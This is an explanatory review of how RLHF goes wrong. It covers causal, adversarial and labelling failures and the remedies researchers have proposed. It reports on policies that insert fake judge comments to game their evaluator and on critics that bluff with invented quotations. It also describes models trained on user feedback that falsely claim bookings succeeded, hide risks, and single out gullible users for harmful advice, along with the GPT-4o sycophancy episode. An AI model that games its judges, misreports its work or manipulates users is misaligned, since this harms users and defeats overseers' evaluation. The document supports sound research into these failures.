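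The policy trained with the judge alone learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and by 60%, nearly all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

The critics exploited the judge too. In early experiments without a length limit, they wrote ever longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept critics from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

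They also weakened the judge by turning off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Critics then bluffed, sometimes with invented quotations, and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply brought accuracy nearly back to the level of the normal judge with one critique. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, as labellers usually do in RLHF, the policy learned to exploit it faster than when it judged single solutions.

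None of this shows that debate would help human labellers. According to Kenton and colleagues' review of earlier work, short debates did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy on the reading task that Wen and colleagues later used. In another study, debate helped when skilled people argued the two sides but not when GPT-4 did. Maths also suits debate well because a judge can check a disputed step, whereas on subjective questions a judge may find it much harder to tell a merely persuasive objection from a sound one.

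### Expert audits, more time and delayed outcomes

The choice among other remedies depends on why the labellers were wrong. Extra time helps if they could have found the mistake but had to hurry. If the log they are checking is empty, they need a fuller record, and extra time won't help. Expert audits help when labellers lack the skill to judge an output, and checking delayed outcomes helps when even experts cannot judge it in advance.

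#### Expert audits

Moya and colleagues show how audits can get around their three limits. An audit reveals whether an accepted response is correct, which rules out every account that disagrees with the result. They add a correction to each training step that makes audited errors rarer. They choose its direction so that it does not change how fast the acceptance rate grows at that moment. Since every accepted response is either correct or an error, any probability the correction takes from errors goes to correct responses.

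Their Theorem 5.1 guarantees fewer errors and more correct responses at a given step if the audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces and the correction outweighs the reward's push towards errors. If the correction also keeps a minimum effectiveness κ throughout training, the share of errors among accepted responses at time t is at most

q₀e^(−λκt) + (D / 4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here q₀ is the starting share of errors, λ is the strength of the correction, and D is an upper limit on the reward's push towards errors. If errors start at 30%, D is 0.4 and λκ is 1, the limit on their share falls towards 10%. If λκ is 4 instead, it falls towards 2.5%. Auditing only some errors can also work, provided correcting those makes the others rarer too.

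They tested the method on a small language model that had to replace digits in a sequence by given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right but earlier ones wrong, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised correctness to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them still gave 95.2%. This was an easy case, because the errors came mainly from copying the hint and the audits were always right. Real experts make mistakes, and a policy may produce many unrelated kinds of error.

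Developers who use audits in RLHF should not simply add them to the ordinary labels. Suppose labellers made 10,000 comparisons and preferred the polished wrong answer in 7,000. If experts add 500 comparisons and choose the correct answer every time, the wrong answer still wins two-thirds of the total. Reversing the preference would take more than 4,000 expert comparisons, or a weight of more than eight on each of the 500. Weighting a few audits heavily makes the result noisier, and Moya and colleagues warn of the same problem when only a small share of responses is audited.

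#### More time

The reading task suggests that time can matter a lot. For each question, its answer key combined the verdicts of three to five people who had no time limit, whereas the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study had three minutes and were often wrong. But the comparison is loose, because combining verdicts removes some individual mistakes and the people who produced the answer key were not reading an argument from a model trained to persuade. Wen and colleagues did not vary the time limit, so their study cannot show how many errors a longer one would have prevented.

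Longer judgements also cost more. A developer who can pay for 1,000 hours of labelling gets 20,000 labels at three minutes each or 2,000 at thirty minutes each. The larger set does more to reduce the reward model's error, while the smaller one may reduce labeller error. The extra time is wasted when the policy's outputs are easy to judge, but the extra labels help little when most labellers make the same mistake.

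#### Delayed outcomes

People can also judge an output after seeing its consequences. A program that looked correct may crash, and a product that an assistant recommended may lack a promised feature. Suppose a certain kind of wrong answer leads to visible problems in 20% of uses, and correct answers do in 5%. Over 100 uses, we would expect about 20 problems from the wrong answers and 5 from the correct ones, which is enough to tell them apart even though labellers rated them equally at first.

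However, outcomes are often hard to attribute. A purchase may disappoint for reasons unrelated to the advice, and a buyer who never learns of a better product will not report a bad recommendation. Some harm, such as a security flaw nobody has exploited, may stay hidden for years.

Waiting for consequences also makes on-policy relabelling harder. If they take a month to appear, the labels describe the policy from a month ago, and the current policy may make a different kind of error. *RLHS* (2025) proposes simulating the consequences instead. That avoids the delay, but a simulation that misses the same consequences as the labellers would not change their judgements.

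## Causal Goodhart and features that accompany quality without producing it

A reward model can learn to reward the wrong features even when labellers judge every answer correctly, because a comparison records which answer was better but not why. If the better answers in the data also tended to be longer, better formatted, more confident or more agreeable to the user, the reward model may give higher scores for those features too. Causal Goodhart occurs when the policy then raises its score by adding those features without improving its answers.

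### How a reward model comes to credit length

Suppose every comparison pairs a long answer with a short one, and the long one is better 80% of the time because it contains more information. Labellers always choose the better answer, regardless of length. The reward model can identify the better answer from content alone only 70% of the time, whether that answer is the long one or the short one.

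The Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these choices add 0.85 points for looking better and 1.39 points for being longer. When the two cues conflict, the reward model scores the longer answer higher. This is the better prediction on this data, because the longer answer wins 63% of such comparisons. More data of the same kind would not change either number.

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analyse this effect for scores that are a weighted sum of features. Take one measure of quality and one irrelevant feature. Let m_q and m_f be the winners' average lead over the losers in each, scaled so that the squared leads average 1, and let ρ be the average product of the two leads. Their solution then makes the weight on the irrelevant feature proportional to

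(m_f − ρ × m_q) / (1 − ρ²)

If m_q is 0.6 and m_f and ρ are both 0.5, the irrelevant feature gets a weight of 0.27 and quality gets 0.47. If m_f is 0.3 instead, the irrelevant feature gets no weight, because its link with quality already explains all of its lead. That can happen when the reward model measures everything labellers respond to, so that length adds no information. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues treat such an exact balance as an exception.

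They also tested a neural network on comparisons in which the irrelevant features pointed to the worse answer. Its accuracy stayed at about 25% even as they added training data. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues similarly that, in text classification, a simple model trained only on the original examples cannot distinguish the two kinds of feature, because both predict the label.

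In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's effect came from response length. They trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three sets of comparisons: human judgements of answers to general questions, upvotes on technical answers, and automatically generated preferences between chatbot replies.

| | General questions | Technical questions | Chatbot replies |
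|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won by the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length in tokens, before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain left when comparing answers of similar length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On general questions, longer answers won only slightly more comparisons than shorter ones, yet the reward correlated closely with length. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had learned little from most comparisons, and that their most confident predictions, including the wrong ones, favoured longer answers.

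They also replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded answers for approaching a target length. Against the untrained policy, policies trained with this rule won 56%, 59% and 64% of comparisons on the three tasks, while policies trained with ordinary reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%. Language models judged these comparisons and may have favoured longer answers. Length can also carry real information, so the figures don't show how much of the effect was error.

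*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) studies sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues cite it as evidence that policies learn to agree with users' beliefs because agreement raises the reward.

Newer reward models still have such weaknesses. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one planted flaw. In the legal and policy questions, the flawed answers were on average only 1% longer than the sound ones, so length could not explain the results. When the flaw was excessive agreement or missing caveats, the reward models scored the sound answer higher in 63% to 86% of pairs. When the flaw was only that hedges had been removed, they did so in 21% to 77% of pairs. These tests do not show whether the people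 who labelled the models' training data also favoured confident answers.

Progress on length is clearer. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains a reward model to separate features that determine quality from those that merely accompany it. On maths answers, the model's average score barely changed with length (the standard deviation across length groups was 0.03).

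### How optimisation can repair the error by accident

In the example, padding an answer raises its reward by 1.39 points without making it any better. If β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.5, the optimal policy multiplies the ratio of long to short answers by 16. If long and short answers start in equal shares, long answers rise to 94% of outputs.

Much of the extra length is now padding. If the longer answer is better in only half of the new long–short pairs, fresh labels will show no advantage for length, and a reward model trained on them alone would give length roughly zero points. Training the policy has in effect served as an experiment on length, much as handing out umbrellas would show that umbrellas don't cause rain.

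Keeping the old comparisons weakens this repair. Among 10,000 random pairs of new outputs, only about 1,100 contain one long and one short answer. If the developers add those 1,100 to 10,000 old long–short pairs, the credit for length falls only from 1.39 to 1.21 points. They could instead pair new long answers with short ones from an earlier policy, so that all 10,000 new pairs contain one long and one short answer. If the long answer wins in half of those pairs, the credit falls to 0.62 points.

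### When the feature cancels

The repair depends on pairs that differ in the feature. Suppose the reward model scores an answer as

r = a × quality + b × feature

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores:

r(A) − r(B) = a × (difference in quality) + b × (difference in feature)

If both answers have the feature to the same degree, the second term is zero for every value of b. The label can still change a, but it carries no direct information about b.

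The table shows how quickly that information runs out. It gives the expected number of useful pairs among 10,000 random ones and the approximate 95% margin of error for b when its true value is near zero and quality is evenly matched.

| Outputs with the feature | Pairs that differ in it | Margin of error for b |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | ±0.06 |
| 94% | 1,128 | ±0.12 |
| 99% | 198 | ±0.28 |
| 99.9% | 20 | ±0.88 |
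| 100% | 0 | No estimate |

Once every output has the feature, relabelling random pairs can leave the reward model wrongly crediting the feature indefinitely. Developers therefore need to relabel while the policy still produces outputs both with and without the feature, or bring in earlier outputs that lack it.

### A bias that always comes with quality

Even pairs that differ in the feature don't help if the answer with the feature is always the better one. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee built such a case in *Alignment Tampering*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter language model so that, when a prompt contained the phrase "can you", it wrote either good answers that kept mentioning "AI" or poor, often harmful answers that did not. They engineered this link between keyword and quality, and leave open whether ordinary training would produce one.

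GPT-4.1 ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst formed a comparison. Only the winner had the keyword in 41.2% of comparisons, and only the loser did in 0.12%. When two answers had similar content, though, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the keyword 79.4% of the time. But on similar pairs, the reward model trained on its rankings gave the answer with the keyword the higher score 76.9% of the time. This was model error, because the reward model had learned a preference its labeller did not have.

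Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers with the keyword from 19% to 100%. Quality rose as well, so a developer who tracked only the win rate would have seen steady progress.

Hahm and colleagues varied the conditions to find out what drives the effect:

| Experiment | Answers with the keyword |
|---|---|
| Best of 16 answers, original policy | 20% → 60% |
| Best of 16, link present on all prompts | 45.4% → 97.2% |
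| Best of 16, keyword answers only slightly better | 11.0% → 33.2% |
| Best of 16, keyword answers no better | No increase |
| Reinforcement learning of a different, unmodified model (Qwen3-4B) on the biased comparisons | 10.0% → 21.4% |

A small difference in quality was therefore enough without the hidden trigger. In another test, bias grew even when only 5% of the training comparisons had a biased winner and an unbiased loser. The researchers also built policies with nine other biases, including brand promotion, sexist propaganda and expressions of self-preservation, and best-of-n sampling amplified all nine.

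Twenty crowdworkers each picked the best and worst of four answers for 50 prompts, to check the labels against human judgement. In 36.1% of the usable cases only the best answer had the keyword, and in 1.3% only the worst did. People therefore made much the same choices as GPT-4.1. The survey didn't test whether people liked the keyword itself, because no two answers differed only in whether they had the keyword.

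#### Outside reward models

Reward models trained on other data did not solve the problem. Hahm and colleagues tried four outside reward models, which scored the keyword version higher in only 13% to 30% of pairs with similar content. But best-of-n sampling still selected more keyword answers as n grew. One of these reward models gave the policy's keyword answers an average score of −6.3, compared with −37.4 for the policy's other answers.

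In the formula above, b was negative, but the difference in quality outweighed it. Relabelling cannot correct this, because the better answers available did contain the keyword. The policy first has to produce good answers without the keyword, so that the reward model has something better to select.

#### Five rounds of relabelling

The earlier experiment in which GPT-4.1 labelled new outputs over five rounds is an example of the cancellation. The table gives the make-up of the pooled comparisons.

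| Round | Only the winner biased | Both biased | Only the loser biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% | 3.1% | 0.12% |
| 2 | 28.5% | 34.4% | 0.08% |
| 3 | 22.5% | 49.7% | 0.06% |
| 4 | 18.3% | 59.4% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 16.9% | 64.5% | 0.04% |

Bias rose about as fast in the second and third rounds as in the first. It rose more slowly in the fourth, and only the fifth suppressed it substantially, with smaller gains in quality.

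Hahm and colleagues attribute the late suppression to the dilution described earlier, but the number of comparisons in which only the winner was biased grew. If each prompt supplied one comparison, as in the first round, the percentages imply an increase from about 2,110 to 2,590. The number in which only the loser was biased stayed at about six.

The comparisons that differed in the keyword therefore favoured it as strongly as before. The decline may have occurred because comparisons between two biased answers improved the reward model's estimates of quality, leaving less for the keyword to explain, but the experiment didn't test this. Either way, the experiment gives little reason to expect quick repair while the policy's good answers all share the same bias.

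### When labellers like the feature

The cases so far assume that labellers are indifferent to the feature or dislike it. If they like it, new labels move b towards their own preference instead of towards zero, as with the polished wrong answers described earlier.

The original comparisons cannot separate labeller error from model error. In the data that Singhal and colleagues used, longer answers may have won because they contained more information, because labellers liked length, or both. Showing labellers two versions of an answer that differ only in length would help separate these explanations. If labellers split evenly, any credit the reward model gives for length is model error. If 60% choose the longer version, part of that credit is labeller error. The same test applies to agreement with the user, which end users rating their own conversations may reward more than hired labellers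 do.

### Creating the missing contrast

Developers can also create comparisons in which the feature and quality come apart, without waiting for the policy to produce them.

#### Rebalancing and mismatched answers

The simplest approach is to discard comparisons until longer answers win as often as shorter ones. Another is to take an answer that lost its original comparison and mark it as the winner over a good answer to a different question, which puts the good answer's length and style on the losing side. Singhal and colleagues tested both. Each cell below gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its score and answer length.

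| Training data | General questions | Technical questions | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| With mismatched answers | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing the data by length removed the correlation between length and reward on two tasks but reduced accuracy on all three, almost to chance on general questions. Those reward models had relied on length because they had learned little else. Adding mismatched answers preserved accuracy but only partly removed the correlation.

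The effect on the policy was also uneven. On technical questions, the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the standard policy, and simulated judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On chatbot replies, they preferred its answers only 44% of the time.

Hahm and colleagues used their engineered bias to test a reward model trained with mismatched answers. With this model, the keyword appeared in at most 67% of answers, but the policy's win rate against its starting point reached only 70%. Another method, averaging the parameters of several reward models, achieved a win rate above 90%, but the keyword spread to every answer.

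#### Edited pairs

Editing an answer allows finer control. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy. The model then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of those qualities. The original and the rewrite form a new comparison, with the better version marked as the winner.

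A rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. To stop the reward model from crediting the length, one method attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and marks them as a tie. The difference in length remains, but neither answer is relevant to the new question. The method then trains the reward model mainly on new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or predicts with low confidence.

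Developers don't have to know in advance which irrelevant features to look for. Srivastava and colleagues report an improvement of up to 5.4% in average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, with gains of up to 13.2% in its safety category. But their method depends on what the language model treats as quality. If it treated a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, the reward model would learn that mistake from the edited pairs.

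Adding edited pairs to the training data is not always enough. Liu and colleagues retrained their eight reward models on about 150 pairs of sound and flawed answers mixed with ordinary comparisons. On the kinds of flaw that one model handled worst, retraining raised the share of pairs in which it scored the sound answer higher from 46% to only 54%.

Their alternative changes the reward model directly. The score is a weighted sum of the numbers that represent an answer inside the model. Liu and colleagues find the average difference in these numbers between the flawed and sound answers in the pairs that fooled the model, and remove that direction from the weights. This raised the same model's rate to 83%. On the targeted flaws, the method did better than retraining in all eight models, although performance on other flaws fell by up to two percentage points in three of them. The method still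 needs people who can tell sound answers from flawed ones. For the legal and policy questions, two attorneys drafted or revised the sound answers, and law students reviewed the pairs.

#### Training on ties

A tie is a pair of equally good answers that differ in an irrelevant feature. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues add ties to the ordinary comparisons and choose the winner of each at random. In the length example, the reward model gives the longer answer in a tie an 80% chance of winning, but the random labels make it the winner only half the time. Training therefore pushes the weight on length towards zero. Because the two answers are equally good, the random labels don't directly change the weight on quality.

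They derive a limit on the weight that remains in their linear model. If ordinary comparisons make up a share α of the data and the irrelevant features vary equally in all directions, the weight shrinks to at most

α / (α + (1 − α) × s)

of its original size. Here s is the variance of the irrelevant features in ties divided by their variance in ordinary comparisons. If a quarter of the data are ties and s is 1, up to 75% of the weight remains. If s is 5, at most 37.5% remains, so a few ties with large contrasts can do as much as many with small ones.

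One test of the idea used a language model that chose between two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features such as the building's age correlated with quality in the training data but did not affect it.

| Test data | Ordinary comparisons only | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same links as in training | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| Links weakened | 74.0% | 82.9% |
| Links reversed | 64.2% | 86.7% |

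Both versions used direct preference optimisation. Its training loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, so the argument about ties should also apply to separate reward models.

In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) rank ties by the difference between the model's two scores, which takes little computation. A tie with a large difference strongly corrects the mistaken credit, while one that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. With 500 ties in a similar hotel task, this method reached 92.1% accuracy when the links were reversed, compared with 74.6% for ties chosen at random. In a second task, where safe answers usually contained more emojis during training and fewer in the test, accuracy was 68.4% with ranked ties and 59.3% with random ones.

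The ranking could cause trouble outside such controlled tasks, because a large score difference may mean either that the model is crediting an irrelevant feature or that one answer really is better and someone has wrongly called the pair a tie. In the second case, selecting the largest differences would favour the most damaging labelling mistakes. The researchers knew exactly which features were irrelevant in their experiments, and they leave open how to construct reliable ties from natural data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) also tests its remedy for sycophancy on an engineered link between the phrase "Yes, you are right." and correct answers.

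Ties can also counter labeller error, provided that someone other than the original labellers decides which answers are equally good. If labellers prefer the longer of two equally informative answers, asking them again preserves that preference, but marking the pair as a tie overrides it. A discussion of the forum post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* notes that developers cannot observe true quality, so they have to rely on careful judgement to find ties. Training on those ties can therefore reduce the credit for features that sway only hasty judgement, but it cannot correct mistakes that careful judges also make.

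## Adversarial Goodhart and optimisation against the labelling process

Adversarial Goodhart involves an opponent who works against the developers and can respond to their repairs, whereas the failures described so far can happen without one. If developers correct the score of one kind of overrated answer, the opponent can look for another or try to change the labels.

### Three uses of "adversarial"

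Researchers use the word for three situations that call for different remedies.

| Situation | Does it involve an agent with its own goal? | What new labels from the same people do |
|---|---|---|
| Training or best-of-n search finds outputs that the reward model overrates | No | Correct the scores if labellers can see the fault |
| The policy's outputs influence the people or data that set its future reward | Not necessarily | Help only if the labellers still judge correctly and the reward model can learn from them |
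| People give false labels to influence the policy | Yes | Make the reward model better at predicting the false labels |

Under Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with its own goal. Best-of-n sampling has no goal of its own, so the reward model errors it exposes belong to the other three variants, even though machine-learning researchers often call inputs that trigger such errors "adversarial examples".

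Their definition covers two kinds of case. In one, which they connect with Campbell's law, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and prepares the options accordingly. Suppose a reward model overrates polished writing, and a contractor who supplies candidate answers wants to promote a brand. The contractor submits polished answers that mention the brand and an equal number of plain answers that don't. The collection looks balanced, but the reward model scores the polished answers higher and so selects the ones that mention the brand. The engineered link between a keyword and quality in *Alignment Tampering* has the same structure.

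In the other kind, which they call cobra effects, the incentive the regulator offers creates the conflicting goal. For example, a developer who pays labellers per comparison gives them a reason to click quickly instead of reading.

People who label strategically clearly meet the definition. A policy is harder to classify. Training rewards it for a high score, which resembles the incentive in a cobra effect, but ordinary training does not reward it for changing the labels or the next reward model, so any such change may be a side effect. The definition fits more clearly if the policy chooses outputs because of their effect on its future reward.

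Gao and colleagues define adversarial Goodhart more narrowly, as the policy actively manipulating the reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that their scaling laws might stop holding once models could. Since then, language models have learned during training to influence the judges and users who score them, though these cases do not establish that the models had goals of their own.

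### How a policy shapes its next reward model

In iterated RLHF, the policy writes the outputs that labellers judge, so it affects what the next reward model learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other responds. The policy moves first by producing outputs, and the reward model responds by fitting the labels on them. The policy's final result is

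F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, φ*(θ) for the reward-model parameters that best fit the labels on that policy's outputs, and J for the average reward minus the KL penalty.

A change in θ affects F by changing both the outputs and the reward model that will score them after retraining. Ordinary policy training accounts only for the change in outputs, because it treats the current reward model as fixed. Gauthier and colleagues argue that this omission can lead to what they call "alignment collapse", in which the policy keeps exploiting the reward model's errors despite repeated retraining.

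#### A failure with correct labels

The earlier answer-length example shows how this can happen. The human score is 2 points for a 100-word answer, rises to 3 at 150 words, and falls back to 2 at 200. Suppose the labels are correct, but the reward model can only represent the effect of length as a straight line. In each round, labellers compare the policy's current answers with 100-word answers from the reference policy, and the developers retrain the reward model on the latest comparisons.

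At 180 words, the current answers are worth 2.4, which is 0.4 more than the reference answers. The reward model fits this difference exactly by adding 0.05 points for every 10 extra words, so it still rewards longer answers even though the current ones are already too long. If the policy moves in small steps without a KL penalty, it keeps lengthening its answers until they reach 200 words, where the reward model's line becomes flat. At that length, they are no better than the 100-word answers it started with.

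The labellers never make an error, and the reward model correctly predicts every comparison in its latest training data. The policy fails because the reward model is wrong about the effect of making answers slightly longer or shorter.

Suppose the policy's training took the next round of labels into account. Moving from 180 to 190 words would raise the current score by 0.05. But labellers would find a lead of only 0.2, so retraining would take away 0.25. The combined effect, −0.2, matches the real loss of quality. A policy trained on that combined effect would stop at 150 words.

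The failure also depends on how developers pair the answers. If labellers compared two current answers of 175 and 185 words, they would choose the shorter one, and the reward model would start to penalise length. A more flexible reward model trained on comparisons from every round could also find the peak.

#### The steering term

Gauthier and colleagues derive a general version of this correction. Training that accounts for both effects is equivalent to ordinary training on an effective reward:

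effective reward(x, y) = r(x, y) + ḡ · I(x, y)

The first term is the current score of output y for prompt x. The second is the steering term. I(x, y) measures how the reward model's best-fitting parameters would shift if y had slightly more weight in the training data. The vector ḡ measures how the average score of the policy's outputs responds to a change in each parameter. Their product is the change in the policy's average score after retraining if the policy produces y slightly more often.

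The exact term is too expensive to compute for a large model, so they approximate it by the effect of training on an output on that output's own score. If the reward model minimises squared error, this gives

−(r − U) × ‖∇r‖²

where U is the true utility and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly the score depends on the reward model's parameters. If the reward model overrates an output, r exceeds U and the policy receives a penalty. An underrated output earns a bonus.

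A simple kind of reward model shows why foresight helps. Suppose the model minimises squared error without further constraints and can shift all its scores by a constant. Its average score on its training outputs then exactly equals the average label. A policy that foresees retraining can therefore raise its average score only by producing outputs that earn better labels. With pairwise comparisons, the match is no longer exact.

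Under this argument, foresight is only as good as the labels, which Gauthier and colleagues assume reflect true utility. If labellers can be misled, a policy that anticipates their verdicts has an incentive to produce whatever misleads them. Such a policy would also be closer to the original definition of adversarial Goodhart, because its training would reward it for influencing its future reward.

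#### When collapse occurs

The general formula shows what ordinary training omits, but it does not prove that ordinary training always fails. Gauthier and colleagues prove that it does fail in a special case, where an output is a list of numbers, the reward model is a weighted sum of those numbers, and true utility peaks at one target output. The policy always chooses the output with the highest score under the current weights, minus a penalty for large numbers.

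Retraining then scales all the weights up or down by the same factor, so the policy can move only along its starting direction, and it settles beyond the best point on that line. In the related simulation, an output has 50 numbers, and utility peaks at 10 when the first three equal 2 and the other 47 equal zero. With that simulation's constants and typical starting weights, utility at the best point on the line is about 6, but the policy in the idealised case would settle where utility is about 3.9.

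The paper gives two accounts of the feedback loop. In the main text, retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. In an appendix, retraining may correct those errors, but the policy will already be exploiting others. The appendix's account fits better with the evidence that relabelling corrects known mistakes.

The derivation also assumes that the reward model trains nearly to convergence between policy updates and that its training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. Strong convexity guarantees a single best set of parameters. Gauthier and colleagues checked this condition for a small neural network at 81 points during training, and it failed at every one. The exact and approximate corrections still pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions.

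A test of when collapse occurs used a similar network. The reward model had two hidden layers of 32 units and kept only the latest 50 outputs, all with exact labels. The policy first approached the best output and then drifted away. With the steering correction, the policy converged on the best output, but the correction used the true utility, which developers do not have.

Enlarging the reward model's hidden layers to 256 units also helped, largely eliminating the collapse. Increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 did not reliably prevent it, but keeping every output let ordinary training approach the optimum. Developers who use a large reward model and pool their comparisons may therefore avoid much of the problem without changing policy training.

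#### The Llama experiment

Gauthier and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, for 500 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt, the training method selected one, and both the policy and the reward model learned from it. The reward model could update only its final layer, which limited what it could learn. A frozen copy of Llama supplied the preferences.

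They tested two forms of the steering correction. One used the frozen model's actual preferences to determine how much the reward model overrated each answer. The other needed no extra preferences and estimated this error from how the reward model's scores changed in its last update. The trained policies answered 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods, and another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared their answers.

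| Comparison with standard iterated RLHF | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction based on actual preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction based on reward-model changes | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

The first correction produced the larger improvement, but it used the frozen model's preferences on all eight candidates, while standard training used a preference only on the selected answer. The table doesn't show this difference. The second correction is the fairer test, and its advantage over standard training was small (one-sided p = 0.029). Each method had only one training run, so the p-value reflects variation between questions, not between runs.

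The choice of labeller makes the result harder to interpret. The frozen model chose the answer to which it assigned the higher probability per word fragment, so the correction may have helped partly by keeping the policy close to its starting point. Gauthier and colleagues compared the trained policies with each other, not with the original model, so the results do not show whether standard training made its answers worse. The first correction also sometimes led the policy to decline easy questions, and the judge's instructions penalised confident falsehoods. The experiment suggests the correction can be useful in a small system, but it does not show how common alignment collapse is in larger ones.

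### Policies that influence the people who rate them

A policy can also affect its future reward by changing what people notice, believe or do before they rate it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated users who gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the latest policy talked to users, and the researchers trained it on the users' ratings. This was on-policy relabelling with users as the labellers. There was no separately trained reward model, so the results could not be explained by a reward model predicting the ratings badly.

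They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already received safety training, and created four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy-style conversations, users approved when the model supported harmful behaviour they already wanted to engage in. The model learned to encourage it.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool failed but users could not see the error. The model learned to claim success or steer users away from booking.
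- In conversations about a harmful choice, users who made it had a good experience at first and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- In political conversations, users approved of agreement. The model learned to endorse even extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. The same thing happened with several Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The simulated ratings do not show how often real users would respond this way, and Williams and colleagues call the conversations about harmful choices unrealistic.

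#### Targeting a small minority

In another experiment, only some of the users in the therapy-style conversations rewarded harmful advice. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, while other users appeared independent. Even when the susceptible users made up only 2% of users, the model learned to give them harmful advice and treated the others appropriately. It could also do this when the descriptions did not directly call the susceptible users gullible.

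Suppose 2% of users are susceptible to a piece of harmful advice, which gains one point with them and loses one point with anyone else. If the model cannot tell the two groups apart, the advice has an average reward of −0.96, and training suppresses it. If the model can recognise the susceptible users, it can give the advice only to them, gaining a full point in their conversations and losing nothing elsewhere. The other 98% of ratings cannot prevent this, because they contain no information about how the model treats the susceptible users.

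General tests can miss such behaviour for the same reason. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not differ from the original model's. To detect the behaviour, a test has to include conversations like those in which it developed.

More ratings from the same users would continue to reward the harmful behaviour. Outside labellers would help with the therapy-style conversations, where they could often recognise the harmful advice. They would have more difficulty recognising when a booking assistant has invented a plausible reason not to travel.

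#### Remedies that changed the behaviour

Williams and colleagues mixed existing safety data into the training. This barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy-style conversations, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the total. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, which could give developers false confidence.

They also used another language model to remove conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best everywhere. In the booking task, the filter stopped the policy from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. But the incentive behind those claims remained, and the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the filter caught less often.

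Paid labellers may be a safer source of feedback than users, because the policy usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn only tactics that win approval from labellers in general, such as the convincing wrong answers discussed earlier. This protection weakens when labellers talk to the model themselves and reveal their views.

The experiments do not settle whether the trained model had a goal of its own. When the researchers let it reason privately, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to manipulate. Williams and colleagues caution that such reasoning may not reflect what produces the answer. Random variation and repeated reward are enough to explain how the behaviour developed.

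### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A related failure occurred in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

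The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, though a thumbs-down often identifies a real problem. In some cases, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made the sycophancy worse.

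None of OpenAI's tests before the release measured sycophancy specifically. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly wrong, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

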